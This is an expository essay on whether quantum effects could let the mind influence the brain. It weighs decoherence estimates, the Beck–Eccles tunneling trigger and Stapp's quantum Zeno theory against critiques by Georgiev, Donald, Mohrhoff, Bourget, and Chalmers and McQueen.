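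Most of the increase comes from the smaller displacement. The decoherence time in their formula is inversely proportional to the displacement, so Tegmark's 24 nanometres would give 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ seconds. The formula also uses the charges of a single tubulin, whereas their example of a collapse after half a second involves a billion tubulins. If the ions near each tubulin disturb it independently, a superposition of all billion would decohere a billion times faster. Without the gel, the decoherence time would then be 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ seconds even with the smaller displacement, which is no longer than Tegmark's estimate.

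Rosa and Faber (2004), in *Quantum Models of Mind*, also conclude that the Penrose–Hameroff theory is incompatible with decoherence. They disagree with parts of the reply by Hagan and colleagues. They also disagree with Tegmark's broader rejection of quantum effects in the brain, because he calculated decoherence times only for specific cases.

### Coherence in biological molecules

Measurements could settle some of these disputes, but *Quantum Biology Using Ultrafast Integrative and Molecular Engineering Tools* reports that researchers have measured decoherence in only a few biological systems, and that it typically takes femtoseconds to picoseconds. The best-known examples are the protein complexes that capture light in photosynthesis, where experimenters saw coherence last longer than expected and still debate its origin.

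Even a long-lived example of this kind would be brief compared with the timescales of neurons. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) argues that microtubules could act as quantum computers, but that a few hundred femtoseconds of coherence would be too short. That is enough for the light-harvesting antennae of marine algae, where entanglement extends over about 4 nanometres, but computing in a microtubule would require entanglement over much longer distances.

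*Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres along microtubules, further than classical models predicted. Other experiments support the idea that many units of tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin, absorb and emit ultraviolet light collectively. This collective behaviour may help protect cells from ultraviolet damage, but it doesn't show that microtubules hold a superposition while a neuron is working, or that a superposition affects whether the neuron fires.

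Gassab and colleagues also caution against inferring coherence from calculations showing that the absorbed energy could be found at any of many tryptophans. This can be true even when the coherences are zero, as in the decohered electron example.

Dewan's formula allows coherence to last longer in microtubules, because their surroundings may have a longer memory than water. Dewan says only that such coherence cannot be excluded. If Tegmark's estimate of 10⁻¹³ seconds is the starting point, a memory of one nanosecond would extend the coherence time to 10⁻¹¹ seconds. Extending it to one millisecond would require a memory of about four months.

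The longest estimates concern the spins of atomic nuclei, which make the nuclei behave like tiny magnets. The physicist Matthew Fisher estimated that the spins of phosphorus nuclei stay coherent for about a second in solution, and for about 10⁵ seconds, or more than a day, inside a Posner molecule, a small cluster of calcium and phosphate. Simulations by Gassab and colleagues, who describe them as preliminary, suggest that the arrangement of phosphates in a Posner molecule helps preserve entanglement. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) notes that Fisher shifted the debate from moving charges to nuclear spins. His estimates and the shorter ones for moving charges could therefore both be correct. Nuclear spins stay coherent because they interact weakly with their surroundings, but this also makes it harder for them to influence a vesicle.

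*Time-Irreversible Quantum-Classical Dynamics of Molecular Models in the Brain* (2025) calls a quantum description of everything in the brain unrealistic, but suggests that spins, ion channels and tunneling protons could be treated quantum mechanically even at room temperature. The trigger that Beck and Eccles proposed for synaptic release is a system of similar size.

### Coherence in the synaptic trigger

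Tegmark's figure for a neuron does not directly refute Beck and Eccles, because their trigger involves one light particle instead of a million ions, and the particle moves only about an ångström, a hundredth of the distance in Tegmark's calculation. Atmanspacher (2009), in the overview *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness*, says such a quantum process lasts at most about 10⁻¹² seconds, while processes in the cell take 10⁻⁹ seconds or more, so the trigger can finish before the rest of the terminal has changed much.

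In the worked example of a hydrogen atom behind a barrier, the atom strikes the barrier about once every 8 femtoseconds, and the trigger stays ready for one picosecond. The atom needs to stay coherent across the barrier for roughly 8 femtoseconds to tunnel at the calculated rate, but it needs to stay coherent for the whole picosecond to end it in a superposition of "crossed" and "not crossed".

Tegmark's collision formula gives a rough estimate of how long the particle would stay coherent if it carried one unit of charge and were exposed to water. Its two positions are 0.1 nanometres apart, more than three times the wavelength of a water molecule, so a single collision is enough to distinguish them. Coherence would then last about 43 femtoseconds, long enough for the particle to strike the barrier five times. An exposed trigger could therefore tunnel, but it would lose its superposition after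 only about a twentieth of the picosecond.

*The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* argues that coherence is better measured in rounds of interaction than in seconds, because molecules in the brain interact with their surroundings repeatedly. By that measure, the exposed trigger stays coherent for one round. A site that kept water out would stay coherent longer. For potassium ions inside the narrow filter of an ion channel, for example, calculated decoherence times are on the order of picoseconds.

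Georgiev and Glazebrook's soliton has some of this protection, since it travels along a protein helix packed too tightly for water to enter. In *Thermal stability of solitons in protein α-helices*, a soliton made of one quantum of vibration lasted about 4 picoseconds on a single chain of the helix, compared with 30 to 40 picoseconds for three quanta in the complete helix. These times are how long the packet of energy held together, and coherence may disappear sooner. The simulation gives the vibration and the rest of the protein separate quantum states at each moment, so it leaves out the entanglement between them, which is a source of decoherence.

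| Process | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One strike on the barrier | 8 femtoseconds | worked example |
| Coherence of one charge exposed to water | about 43 femtoseconds | Tegmark's formula |
| Trigger stays ready | 1 picosecond | assumed in the example |
| Soliton holds together on one chain | about 4 picoseconds | simulation |
| Soliton holds together in a full helix | 30 to 40 picoseconds | simulation |

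Infrared experiments on small peptides suggest that the carbon–oxygen vibration in a soliton loses its energy in about a picosecond, so even the full picosecond of coherence would be difficult to sustain. Nobody appears to have measured a coherence time in a SNARE bundle. Beck's electron trigger can't yet be tested this way because the molecules involved haven't been identified.

Tunneling can still occur when coherence is brief. The standard theory of electron transfer, which Atmanspacher applies to Beck's trigger, gives a steady rate of crossing, which requires coherence between the donor and the acceptor to disappear quickly. Each crossing is a quantum event, but a superposition does not have to last until the vesicle opens.

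The mind in Eccles's proposal would also not need a long-lived superposition if it only selects an outcome, since release and non-release both keep their probabilities after decoherence. But it then makes no difference whether those probabilities came from tunneling or from heat, so decoherence removes any special advantage a tunneling trigger would give the mind.

The collisions also raise the problem of heat again. Tegmark points out that a large object can lose coherence long before it loses much energy, but for an atom-sized object both losses take about the same time. A collision that reveals the trigger particle's position can therefore also substantially change its motion.

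### Coherence between synapses

Eccles's proposal requires an intention to act on thousands of terminals at once. If a shared quantum state coordinated them, their triggers would first have to become entangled. Suppose two triggers are one micrometre apart and each moves one unit of charge by one ångström. Their electrical interaction energy is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ joules. Dividing ħ by this energy gives the time they would need to become entangled, about 50 microseconds, even if nothing between them weakened the force. Each trigger is ready for only a picosecond, which is 50 million times shorter. If each trigger instead moved an electron by ten ångströms, the time needed would fall to about half a microsecond, still far too long.

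The triggers would also have to be ready at the same time. If impulses reach two terminals at random times within the same millisecond, the chance that their picosecond windows overlap is about one in 500 million. If the windows don't overlap, the first trigger would have to preserve its part of the shared state until the second was ready, typically for a substantial fraction of a millisecond.

A superposition shared by many triggers also loses coherence faster. If 1,000 exposed triggers were in a superposition of "all crossed" and "none crossed", a collision with any one of them would distinguish the two alternatives, so the coherence time would fall from 43 femtoseconds for one trigger to 0.04 femtoseconds. Once vesicles open, thousands of transmitter molecules are in different places in the two alternatives, and the superposition becomes more like that of the neuron Tegmark analyzed. He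 argues that even a well-protected quantum system in the brain would lose its coherence as soon as it communicated with the neurons.

*The beta-neurexin/neuroligin-1 interneuronal intrasynaptic adhesion is essential for quantum brain dynamics* gives an essential role to the bond between two proteins that join the two sides of a synapse. Such proteins might offer a link between cells, but they sit in the same warm, wet surroundings as the triggers.

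Fisher's hypothesis relies on nuclear spins that might stay entangled long enough to reach different neurons. *Persistence of Correlations in Neurotransmitter Transport through the Synaptic Cleft* simulates a later step in that process. Transmitter released at the same moment at two synapses reached the receiving cells at nearly the same time, despite its random path across the cleft. The simulations were one-dimensional and assumed the simultaneous release that Fisher's hypothesis has to explain, so they would work equally well if an ordinary signal had caused that release.

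Ordinary signals coordinate synapses, since a single nerve fibre carries the same impulse to many terminals. In *The physical basis of information flow in neural matter*, Pusuluk (2026) includes classical correlations as well as entanglement among the hidden relationships that might influence neurons. He suggests looking for them in ion channels, networks of protons and phosphate-rich structures, and says he is not claiming that thinking depends on large-scale quantum states.

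Eccles could avoid needing entanglement by saying that the mind selects the outcome at each synapse separately and makes the outcomes match. Decoherence would not prevent this, but the matching outcomes would depart from what the Born rule predicts for independent triggers.

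## Can the Zeno effect survive decoherence in the brain?

Stapp built his theory on the assumption that decoherence in the brain is fast. The brain's surroundings would destroy the interference that quantum computers rely on, but Stapp argues that the Zeno effect does not need interference, because each question acts on a whole part of the brain at once. He even considers decoherence useful, because it produces the mixture of nearly classical patterns that a question then sorts.

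Stapp's derivation from 2000 seems to support this. It gives the same result for a mixture as for a superposition, so he calls the effect "just as effective" for a mixture. This is correct for the equation he uses, because each question removes the coherence between "yes" and "no", and losing that coherence beforehand doesn't change the result.

But the equation leaves out the effect of the surroundings between questions. The Zeno effect works by interrupting the build-up of coherence between "yes" and "no". If the surroundings already interrupt it trillions of times a second, asking a question once a millisecond has almost no further effect.

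Critics of Stapp disagree about how much decoherence matters. Bourget (2004), in *Quantum Leaps in Philosophy of Mind*, rejects the arguments from decoherence and criticises the theory on other grounds. Danko Georgiev, who defends a quantum account of vesicle release, considers decoherence fatal to Stapp's model.

### Georgiev's argument and Stapp's objections

Georgiev published his argument in 2012 and summarised the dispute two years later. If mental effort could produce a Zeno effect despite decoherence, he argued, it could also produce paranormal effects on nearby measuring devices. He based this on a theorem that projections acting only on the brain cannot reduce its entropy, a measure of how mixed its state is. Stapp accepted the proof but raised three objections, as Georgiev (2014) reports in *Monte Carlo Simulation of Quantum Zeno Effect in the Brain*:

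- Georgiev's example, the polarisation of a photon, has only two states and is too simple to represent a brain.
- The calculation leaves out collapse, which is essential to Stapp's theory.
- The mind does not have to slow decoherence in order to produce a Zeno effect.

The 2014 paper answers with a simulation that includes collapse and a theorem that covers any number of states.

### An electron in three wells

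Georgiev simulated an electron tunneling between three wells in a row, A, B and C, inside the voltage sensor of an ion channel. When a neuron is close to its firing threshold, a single channel can determine whether it fires, and he estimates that thousands of neurons in the human cortex are this sensitive every second. The usual account of these channels involves the movement of a charged part of the protein and doesn't require electron tunneling, but the simulation can still be used to test Stapp's claim.

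An undisturbed electron that starts in A travels to C and back. Its progress depends on an angle θ that grows steadily with time:

chance of A = ¼(1 + cos θ)²

chance of B = ½ sin² θ

chance of C = ¼(1 − cos θ)²

At 180 degrees the electron is certain to be in C, and at 360 degrees it is back in A.

The first simulation has no decoherence, and the mind asks eight times per trip from A to C which well the electron is in. The angle grows by 22.5 degrees between questions, so an electron in A has a 0.925 chance of still being there at the next one. The computer selects an outcome at random with the correct probabilities, resets the state and repeats. In the run Georgiev shows, the electron stays in A for 19 intervals, then jumps to B and remains there until the run ends.

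That run was somewhat lucky, since by these probabilities only about 23 percent of runs last 19 intervals without a jump. Georgiev considers the Zeno effect to have broken down once the average chance of finding the electron in A falls to one half. By the same formulas, the questions delay this point from about 3 intervals to about 15.

In the second simulation, the surroundings measure the electron's energy once every decoherence time τ, while the mind asks about its position as often as possible. Each of the electron's three energy states is spread over more than one well. An electron in A has probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½ of ending up in these energy states, and the chances of then finding it in A are also ¼, ¼ and ½. The chance that it is back in A after one decoherence time is therefore

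¼ × ¼ + ¼ × ¼ + ½ × ½ = 3/8

| Well before decoherence | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The electron now jumps at random between the wells, which Georgiev compares to a "random telegraph", a signal that switches unpredictably between fixed levels. The chance of staying in A for 23 steps in a row is about one in six billion. Over many runs, the probability of finding the electron in each well approaches 1/3. If the mind asked no questions, the chance of finding the electron in A would fall to 3/8 and stay there, so asking them makes the electron slightly less likely to be in A.

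This result depends on the simulation's assumption that the surroundings measure the energy completely and instantly. The mind then cannot interrupt the process, however often it asks a question. Real surroundings take a short but finite time to act. The electron and its surroundings together obey the Schrödinger equation, so sufficiently frequent questions would hold the electron in A. The questions would have to come faster than the surrounding forces change, which takes 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ seconds by Dewan's figures. The simulation therefore leaves open a Zeno effect at such rates, but it is a fair objection to the rate of one question per millisecond that Stapp proposed in 2014.

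### The entropy theorem

The theorem concerns von Neumann entropy:

entropy = −Σ λ ln λ

The λs are the eigenvalues of the density matrix, which are its diagonal entries once the coherences are zero. The entropy is zero for a single quantum state, even a superposition, and reaches its maximum of ln n when n alternatives are equally likely.

The two-well electron at time T illustrates the proof. Its probabilities are 0.64 and 0.36, and both coherences are 0.48. Reversing the sign of the left-hand amplitude changes the coherences to −0.48. This step is reversible, so it leaves the entropy unchanged. Averaging the original and new matrices cancels the coherences and leaves the probabilities unchanged, just as a question does.

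The average of two density matrices has an entropy at least as high as the average of their entropies, so the question cannot have lowered the entropy, which here rises from zero to 0.65. For a system with more states, Georgiev reverses the sign of each amplitude in turn until all the coherences have cancelled.

This answers the objections that the photon was too simple and that the calculation ignored collapse. A "yes" answer can leave the brain in a single state with zero entropy, but averaging over all the answers, weighted by the Born rule, gives the same density matrix as a calculation without collapse. Georgiev compares this to a lottery, in which a winner gets rich but buying a ticket is still not an effective way to get rich.

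However, successful Zeno experiments also obey the theorem, so it does not show that the Zeno effect fails. In the beryllium experiment, all the undisturbed ions moved to the other level, ending with zero entropy. Four ideal measurements would raise the entropy to 0.66, but they would also keep 62.5 percent of the ions in the starting level. Georgiev's conclusion that mental effort can only make things worse therefore also depends on his assumption about what the surroundings measure.

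### When the mind and the surroundings measure the same thing

In the second simulation, the mind measures position and the surroundings measure energy. Georgiev therefore assumes that the mind's questions do not match the pointer basis, which is the set of states that the surroundings leave stable. Stapp's theory suggests that they match it at least approximately, because his questions pick out patterns of nearly classical brain activity, such as which terminals have released transmitter, and the surroundings record differences of this kind.

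De Barros (2014), in *On a Model of Quantum Mechanics and the Mind*, gives another reason to expect a match. Measuring an atom's spin requires a magnet that separates the possible paths before anyone looks. De Barros argues that the mind has no pointer basis of its own, so physical apparatus and decoherence have to supply one. Stapp calls decoherence helpful but insufficient, because nearly classical states overlap and do not form a unique list of alternatives. He relies on experience to settle which alternatives a question distinguishes.

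Georgiev accepts that a Zeno effect can outlast the decoherence time if the mind's measurement basis matches the one selected by the surroundings. But he says the mind's action is then redundant, because the surroundings already produce the effect. This redundancy can be calculated. He also says that a mind unable to choose its basis has no free will, though this objection is weaker against Stapp, who usually has the brain supply the question and the mind choose only when to ask it.

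Consider the two-well electron again, with surroundings that record which well it is in. Let ω be the rate, in radians per second, at which the angle in its amplitudes grows without disturbance. The surroundings remove coherence at a rate Γ, and the mind asks about the well at random times, r times a second on average. If p_L and p_R are the probabilities of left and right, and c is the size of the coherence, then with a suitable choice of signs:

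dp_R/dt = 2ωc

dc/dt = ω(p_L − p_R) − (Γ + r)c

In the first equation, probability moves to the right in proportion to the coherence. In the second, tunneling builds up coherence, while the surroundings and the questions remove it. The questions have the same effect as slightly faster decoherence.

When Γ is much larger than ω, the gain and loss of coherence quickly balance. Setting the second equation to zero and substituting the result into the first gives the rate at which an electron on the left crosses to the right:

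k = 2ω²/(Γ + r)

Even without questions, decoherence slows the crossing, and in this sense it is itself a Zeno effect. If ω is 5 × 10⁹ radians per second, an undisturbed electron crosses in about 0.3 nanoseconds. With Γ at 10¹³ per second, the average wait is 200 nanoseconds, more than 600 times longer.

The mind's contribution depends on how r compares with Γ. When r is much smaller than Γ, the questions slow the crossing by a fraction of about r/Γ, and evenly spaced questions give the same result.

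| Questions per second | Crossing rate compared with no questions |
|---|---|
| 10³ | lower by one part in 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹² | 91% |
| 10¹³ | 50% |
| 10¹⁴ | 9% |

Stapp quotes William James's remark that effort might prolong an idea by no more than a second, but that second could be critical. If a template would last one second without effort and behaved like this electron, a thousand questions a second would prolong it by 100 picoseconds. Gaining James's extra second would take ten trillion questions a second. This value of Γ favors Stapp's proposal because it corresponds to the longest decoherence time in the range he takes from Tegmark. At the shortest decoherence time, 10⁻²⁰ seconds, a thousand questions a second would add only 10⁻¹⁷ seconds.

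A template involves far more than two states, so these figures are not a prediction for a real brain. But adding states does not by itself help the mind. When the surroundings remove the relevant coherence much faster than the mind poses its questions, the mind has little left to interrupt.

### Questions put to a classical mixture

The limiting case is a mixture in which coherence never builds up between the alternatives. Its density matrix S stays diagonal, and a question that sorts the same alternatives leaves it exactly as it was:

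PSP + (1 − P)S(1 − P) = S

Asking again changes nothing either, so the brain moves between patterns at the same rate however often the mind asks.

As with ordinary exponential decay, the number of questions does not change the template's chance of lasting. If the template for reaching has a constant chance of ending, at a rate of two per second, the chance that it lasts half a second is 0.37, whether the mind asks ten questions in that time or a thousand. A physical signal that refreshed the neurons could prolong the template, but then the cause would be the signal rather than the mind's questions.

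Stapp can still say that a collapse removes real alternatives. De Barros agrees that decoherence does not disprove this view, and thinks it probably makes the view impossible to falsify. But Stapp's theory requires that effort change how long a pattern lasts, and in a classical mixture effort does not change this.

### Stapp's argument from separate brain regions

In *The Quantum-Classical and Mind-Brain Linkages*, Stapp offers a more specific defence. An experience involves many small regions of the brain, each with its own surroundings, and he describes their joint state as a product of wave packets, one per region. The surroundings give each packet a random phase. The theory multiplies the regions' separate probabilities and doesn't rely on interference between them, so these phases don't affect the result. If each of two regions has a 0.99 chance of a "yes", the chance for both is about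 0.98 whatever their phases. Stapp repeats the argument in his 2008 oscillator paper.

The argument is right about phases, but the surroundings also disturb each region's motion. A 40-hertz oscillation in equilibrium with warm tissue has about 160 billion quanta of energy. If it exchanges that energy with its surroundings over about a second, it gains or loses a quantum roughly every 6 picoseconds, which is enough to move it out of the particular packet the question is about.

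These random exchanges make the probability of a "no" grow in proportion to time, so more frequent questions do not reduce it unless they come faster than the surrounding forces change. A broader question would still get a "yes" despite the disturbance, but it would also let the oscillation drift.

### A subspace free of decoherence

Georgiev allows one exception, for decoherence-free subspaces, which are sets of quantum states that all interact with their surroundings in the same way. Superpositions of these states keep their coherence, so questions could produce the ordinary Zeno effect among them.

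The spins of two atomic nuclei give a simple example. Suppose both nuclei sit in the same fluctuating magnetic field, which adds a random phase of +φ to a spin pointing up and −φ to a spin pointing down. If one spin points up and the other down, the phases cancel, whichever one points up. A superposition of "up-down" and "down-up" therefore keeps its coherence, but a superposition of "up-up" and "down-down" loses it because those states acquire phases of +2φ and −2φ.

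The protection depends on how closely the disturbances at the two nuclei match. For rapid random noise, the decoherence rate is proportional to the square of the difference between the fields at the two nuclei, so a 1 percent difference makes coherence last about 10,000 times longer than it would for a single nucleus. To make one question per millisecond useful, a brain would have to extend a coherence time of 10⁻¹³ seconds by a factor of about ten billion, so the disturbances could differ by only about one part in 100,000.

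Such a match is hard to imagine for the charges that move when neurons fire, because charges in different places collide with different water molecules. Nuclear spins are better candidates because their surroundings disturb them less.

The states would also have to include both answers to the mind's question. If the question is whether the template for reaching is present, the surroundings must be unable to distinguish a brain with that template from one without it. Those surroundings include the neurons that would move the arm. The template could cause the movement only if those neurons responded to its presence, and their response would distinguish the two brains.

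Georgiev suggests that reversible quantum operations could move a state into such a protected subspace and later restore it. The brain would need a mechanism that performs both operations accurately before decoherence disrupts them, and the template could act only after leaving the subspace. Georgiev calls this possibility speculative and says its defenders would have to explain which part of the brain escapes decoherence and why.

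## What decides when and what the mind observes?

Even if decoherence were no obstacle, Stapp would still have to explain which questions the mind can put to the brain, when it asks them, and what carries them out. The physicist Matthew Donald raised these points in a review, *On the Work of Henry P. Stapp* (2003), and then argued them with Stapp in *A Debate with Henry Stapp*. Like Stapp, Donald links quantum theory to the mind and accepts that the brain's state is a decohered mixture of nearly classical patterns. But he defends a many-minds interpretation, in which no physical collapse occurs and every observer has a separate stream of experience.

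### Too much freedom

Donald replies that a mind with a truly free choice of questions could bring about almost anything, even if it chose nothing else.

The two-well electron shows why. Suppose it is on the left, behind a barrier too thick for tunneling. The first question is whether it is in a superposition that is nearly all "left" with a little "right". The answer is almost certainly "yes", which puts the electron in that superposition. The next question tests for slightly more "right", and so on. If n equal steps cover the 90 degrees from left to right, the chance that every answer is "yes" is

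[cos²(90°/n)]ⁿ

This probability is 0.78 for ten questions and 0.98 for a hundred. The choice of questions alone can therefore move the electron past the barrier, even though every answer obeys the Born rule.

Donald writes that with this method "any desired future result could be conjured up". He asks why such a mind could not also steer electrons in a laboratory or prey in the ocean. Because questions can change the energy of the system being tested, he also wonders why no animal has evolved to use them to regulate its brain temperature.

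In the debate, Stapp responds by adding a limit to this power. The will can only increase attention to ideas that a collapse has already made actual, so the Zeno effect "merely hangs onto what has already been chosen". This would rule out the series of shifting questions. But the limit does not follow from von Neumann's theory, and Stapp did not keep to it. In his 2014 calculation, a brain rhythm grows through repeated questions about whether it is slightly larger than before.

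Donald wants a rule that assigns a definite set of questions to each brain state. Stapp suggests that the next question is the one most likely to get a "yes". In response, Donald considers a person listening to a Geiger counter that rarely clicks. Silence is the most likely answer in any short interval, so Donald asks whether the listener could keep the counter silent by trying hard not to hear a click.

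Stapp replies that the important choice was to set up the counter, and that the Born rule governs the clicks from then on. He adds that the order of the questions makes no difference. If three outcomes have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, asking about them one at a time, in any order, gives each its correct probability. Donald points out that this is true only if the system does not change between questions. If it does change, order and timing matter, and Stapp's account of effort requires that they matter.

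Stapp also defends the lack of a complete rule by proposing to treat a person's conscious choices as physicists treat the choice of an experiment, as an input from which they calculate the rest. This works in a laboratory, where anyone can inspect the apparatus to see what it measures. But there is no way to tell from inspecting a brain which projection the mind has chosen, so a prediction would need the rule that Stapp leaves out.

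### No apparatus in the brain

The beryllium experiment used a trap, a radio field and a laser. Donald argues that any Zeno effect needs some equipment, and that the Schrödinger equation can describe how it works. He asks what apparatus for this has evolved in the brain. The projections would have to be precise enough to distinguish individual quantum states, and he knows of no biological mechanism above the atomic scale that could even repeat a state that exactly.

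The brain has circuits for making choices. In Donald's example, a diner orders chocolate mousse because activity in the appetite centres outweighs activity in the prefrontal cortex. Another day, the memory of trousers that would not fasten leads to the opposite choice. Donald mainly objects that Stapp never connects this neural activity with the projections that are supposed to represent the choice. Without that connection, Donald thinks, Stapp is relying on a homunculus, a little person inside the brain who can pick out individual quantum states and whose own free will would need explaining.

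Donald says that no biological mechanism is accurate enough, and Stapp agrees. He thinks no ordinary physical process could determine when and what the mind observes, which is why quantum theory needs Process 1 as well as the Schrödinger equation. He asks Donald to imagine an experimenter who can turn a magnet to any angle, and whose brain is equally inclined towards all of them. The angles form a continuum, but the experimenter can have only a limited number of distinguishable experiences of the angle. The Schrödinger equation treats all angles alike, so it cannot determine where one experience ends and the next begins.

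Physicists call this the preferred-basis problem, and defenders of many-worlds have to solve it too. Donald's solution defines in mathematical detail what counts as an observer. By Stapp's count it needs 44 technical hypotheses, which he considers a strong argument against the whole approach. Stapp is right that something has to mark off one experience from another, but it does not follow that the mind does this, or that it can do it faster by trying harder. De Barros considers Stapp's use of the Zeno effect circular and thinks the theory does not solve the mind–matter problem as it stands, though it could be modified.

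### Who asks the questions?

Mohrhoff's *The World According to Quantum Mechanics* lists eighteen errors he finds in Stapp's work. One is that the questioner changes during the argument. At first, the mind chooses which question to ask and when. Later, the brain supplies the question and the mind decides whether to pose it. By the end, the mind only consents to having the question repeated rapidly. Mohrhoff concludes that nature now both asks and answers the questions. Stapp made the mind's freedom plausible by comparing the mind to a physicist who decides what to measure, but in the finished theory the mind makes no such decision.

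Mohrhoff also denies that paying attention is a kind of measurement. A physicist has to choose between some pairs of experiments because no apparatus can perform both at once. A person listening to a conversation may miss what is on television, but only because the brain has limited capacity. The conversation and the television are both present in the same brain state, and the person could attend to either without disturbing the other.

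Deliberation raises a further difficulty. If each plan of action belongs to a different pattern in the mixture, and becoming conscious of one plan removes the others, nobody could compare two plans. If a single pattern can contain both plans, people can compare them, but choosing between them no longer requires a collapse.

Stapp (2001), in *The 18-Fold Way*, replies that a person considers the options one after another, and that each conscious thought involves its own collapse. The patterns in the brain overlap, so a separate process has to pick out the one that goes with each thought. This explains how thoughts can follow one another, but not how the person keeps both options available for comparison after a collapse has removed one. Stapp would need ordinary memory to preserve the options, and then ordinary brain activity could compare them too.

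Mohrhoff's last objection is that the rule selecting the most likely "yes" is a new physical law that works the same way whether or not anyone is conscious. He argues that if the mind can change how often questions are posed, it interferes with that law, much as the mind in Eccles's theory interferes with the Born rule. Stapp answers that the rule was a simple model, "not my final theory", meant to show that the theory could be completed. He adds that it breaks no quantum law because it settles only what those laws leave open.

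That defence does show that the theory is consistent. But the mind has nothing left to do if a physical rule determines both the question and its timing. Without a rule for the timing, the theory cannot predict what effort will achieve. Stapp suggests that experiences help to bring about the next event, and asks why else they would exist, though materialists can also accept that experiences have effects.

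### Waiting for the right answer

Since effort can prolong a "yes" but cannot produce one, Bourget argues that people would often fail to do simple things they had decided to do. He considers someone who wants to lift a little finger and whose brain is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no". To act freely, the person has to wait for a "yes" and then hold it.

Bourget draws on Benjamin Libet's experiments on spontaneous movements for a figure of about 100 milliseconds between the conscious urge to move and the point of no return. People notice that two events are separate only if they are at least about 20 to 50 milliseconds apart, and he assumes that conscious collapses can come no faster. This leaves time for only two to five questions. The chance that none of them gives the right answer is 25 percent for two questions (0.5²) and about 3 percent for five (0.5⁵). Both figures are higher than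 the rate at which healthy people fail to lift a finger when they try.

Stapp could drop the assumption that each collapse is a separately noticeable experience, since he elsewhere proposes one question per millisecond. But the answers to such rapid questions are not independent, because the Zeno effect preserves a wrong answer as well as a right one.

If the mind asks its questions more slowly, it can get fresh answers but cannot hold the right one. If the brain behaved like the two-well electron and had an even chance of changing its answer after 50 milliseconds, each question asked at 20-millisecond intervals would have a 90 percent chance of getting the same answer as the last, but the chance of holding that answer for a full second would be less than 1 percent. Bourget notes that the brain would need very peculiar dynamics to give random answers at one interval and stay almost fixed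 at the other.

The failures would disappear if ordinary brain activity made the intended action very likely before the first question. To fail only once in a thousand attempts, the brain would have to give the right template a probability of 0.999 in advance. But then the brain would already have made the decision, and mental effort could only help carry it out.

### Consciousness against free will

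Bourget also finds a conflict between two parts of Stapp's theory. Stapp explains the unity of consciousness, the way sights, sounds and thoughts belong to a single experience, by saying that one collapse acts on a large part of the brain at once. This requires the content of an experience, including a conscious intention, to correspond to the brain state that the collapse produces.

In Stapp's account of free will, intentions influence when the next questions occur. If brain states correspond to intentions, and intentions to the timing of questions, someone with enough knowledge of the brain could predict the questions without mentioning the mind. Stapp complained that classical physics makes the mind superfluous in just this way. He could deny that brain states correspond to intentions, but then he would lose his explanation of consciousness.

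In *Quantum leaps in the philosophy of mind*, a reply to each of Bourget's objections, Stapp (2004) maintains that a psychophysical process must supplement the purely physical one described by the Schrödinger equation. This suggests a way out of the conflict. If a question has both a mental and a physical side, the brain state could predict it without being its whole cause. But a dualist could say the same about a classical brain, by proposing laws that link each brain state to an experience and let the experience help cause what follows. Stapp would then have less reason to say that only quantum theory gives the mind a causal role.

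Bourget adds that the brain constantly becomes entangled with the air and objects around it, so a collapse in the brain affects them too. Stapp therefore also has to explain why a person's experience doesn't include the air in the room.

### Interpretations with no free question

All these disputes assume that Process 1 is real. In many-worlds and many-minds theories, the Schrödinger equation governs everything, including measurements. Bourget points out that the Zeno effect still occurs in these theories, with branching in place of collapse. But the equation also determines when measurements happen. Donald believes that physical laws fix all future possibilities and their probabilities, so people discover their choices by living through them. To give the mind control over the rate of branching, a dualist would have to add another law of motion, which many-worlds was designed to avoid.

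Bohmian mechanics likewise has no collapse. The initial positions of the particles and the initial quantum state determine which measurements happen, when they happen and what their results are. In the debate, Stapp asks whether the additional variables in such a theory might be mental, but in the standard version they are the positions of particles.

Spontaneous-collapse theories do have real collapses. In the one that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber published in 1986, each particle jumps to a more definite position at random moments, at a proposed average rate of about once every 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years. A milligram of brain tissue contains about 6 × 10²⁰ protons and neutrons, so it would undergo about 60,000 jumps a second whether or not the person was paying attention. The collapse always concerns position, and a constant of nature sets its average rate, so the mind in Stapp's proposal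 could not choose the question or control the timing. The mind in Eccles's proposal could still select among undetermined outcomes, but doing so regularly would violate the theory's statistical predictions.

Even some versions of collapse that rely on measurement are unsuitable. In 1993, Stapp accepted Heisenberg's view that a device such as a Geiger counter can cause a collapse. Bourget observes that a single neuron should then be able to cause one too, leaving no large mixture of brain patterns for the mind to act on. By 1999, Stapp had restricted collapse to whole human brains.

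### Why a sleeper could never wake

In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, the philosophers Chalmers and McQueen (2021) describe Stapp's theory as one in which different collapses can concern different quantities, so it needs an extra process to select the quantity each time. They prefer to study simpler theories of how consciousness causes collapse, in which collapse always concerns the observer's total state of consciousness.

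Suppose an electron is in a superposition of two positions. A detector becomes entangled with it, then the observer's eye, then the early visual system. When the superposition reaches the part of the brain whose state corresponds to conscious experience, the observer would have to see both results at once. If consciousness cannot be in a superposition, everything in the chain collapses to one result at that point, with probabilities given by the Born rule. This account specifies when collapse happens without requiring anyone to choose a question.

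This version fails because of the quantum Zeno effect. A complete ban on superpositions has the same effect as measuring the observer's consciousness continuously. The Schrödinger equation changes states gradually, so a sleeping brain can become conscious only by passing through superpositions of "unconscious" and "conscious" that are at first almost entirely "unconscious". Under the ban, each of these collapses as soon as it begins to form, almost always to "unconscious".

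As a rough illustration, suppose that waking took one second and followed the two-well equations. With a collapse every millisecond, the chance of waking in that time would be about 0.25 percent. With a collapse every microsecond, it would be a thousand times smaller. Under a complete ban, the interval between collapses is zero, and so is the chance of waking. People could "never wake up from a nap", and anyone already awake would be stuck in a single experience. If the early universe contained no consciousness, none could ever have appeared.

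Decoherence undermines Stapp's use of the Zeno effect because his questions come too slowly, but it does not solve this problem. A complete ban acts faster than any force can change, so it would freeze even a brain that decoheres rapidly.

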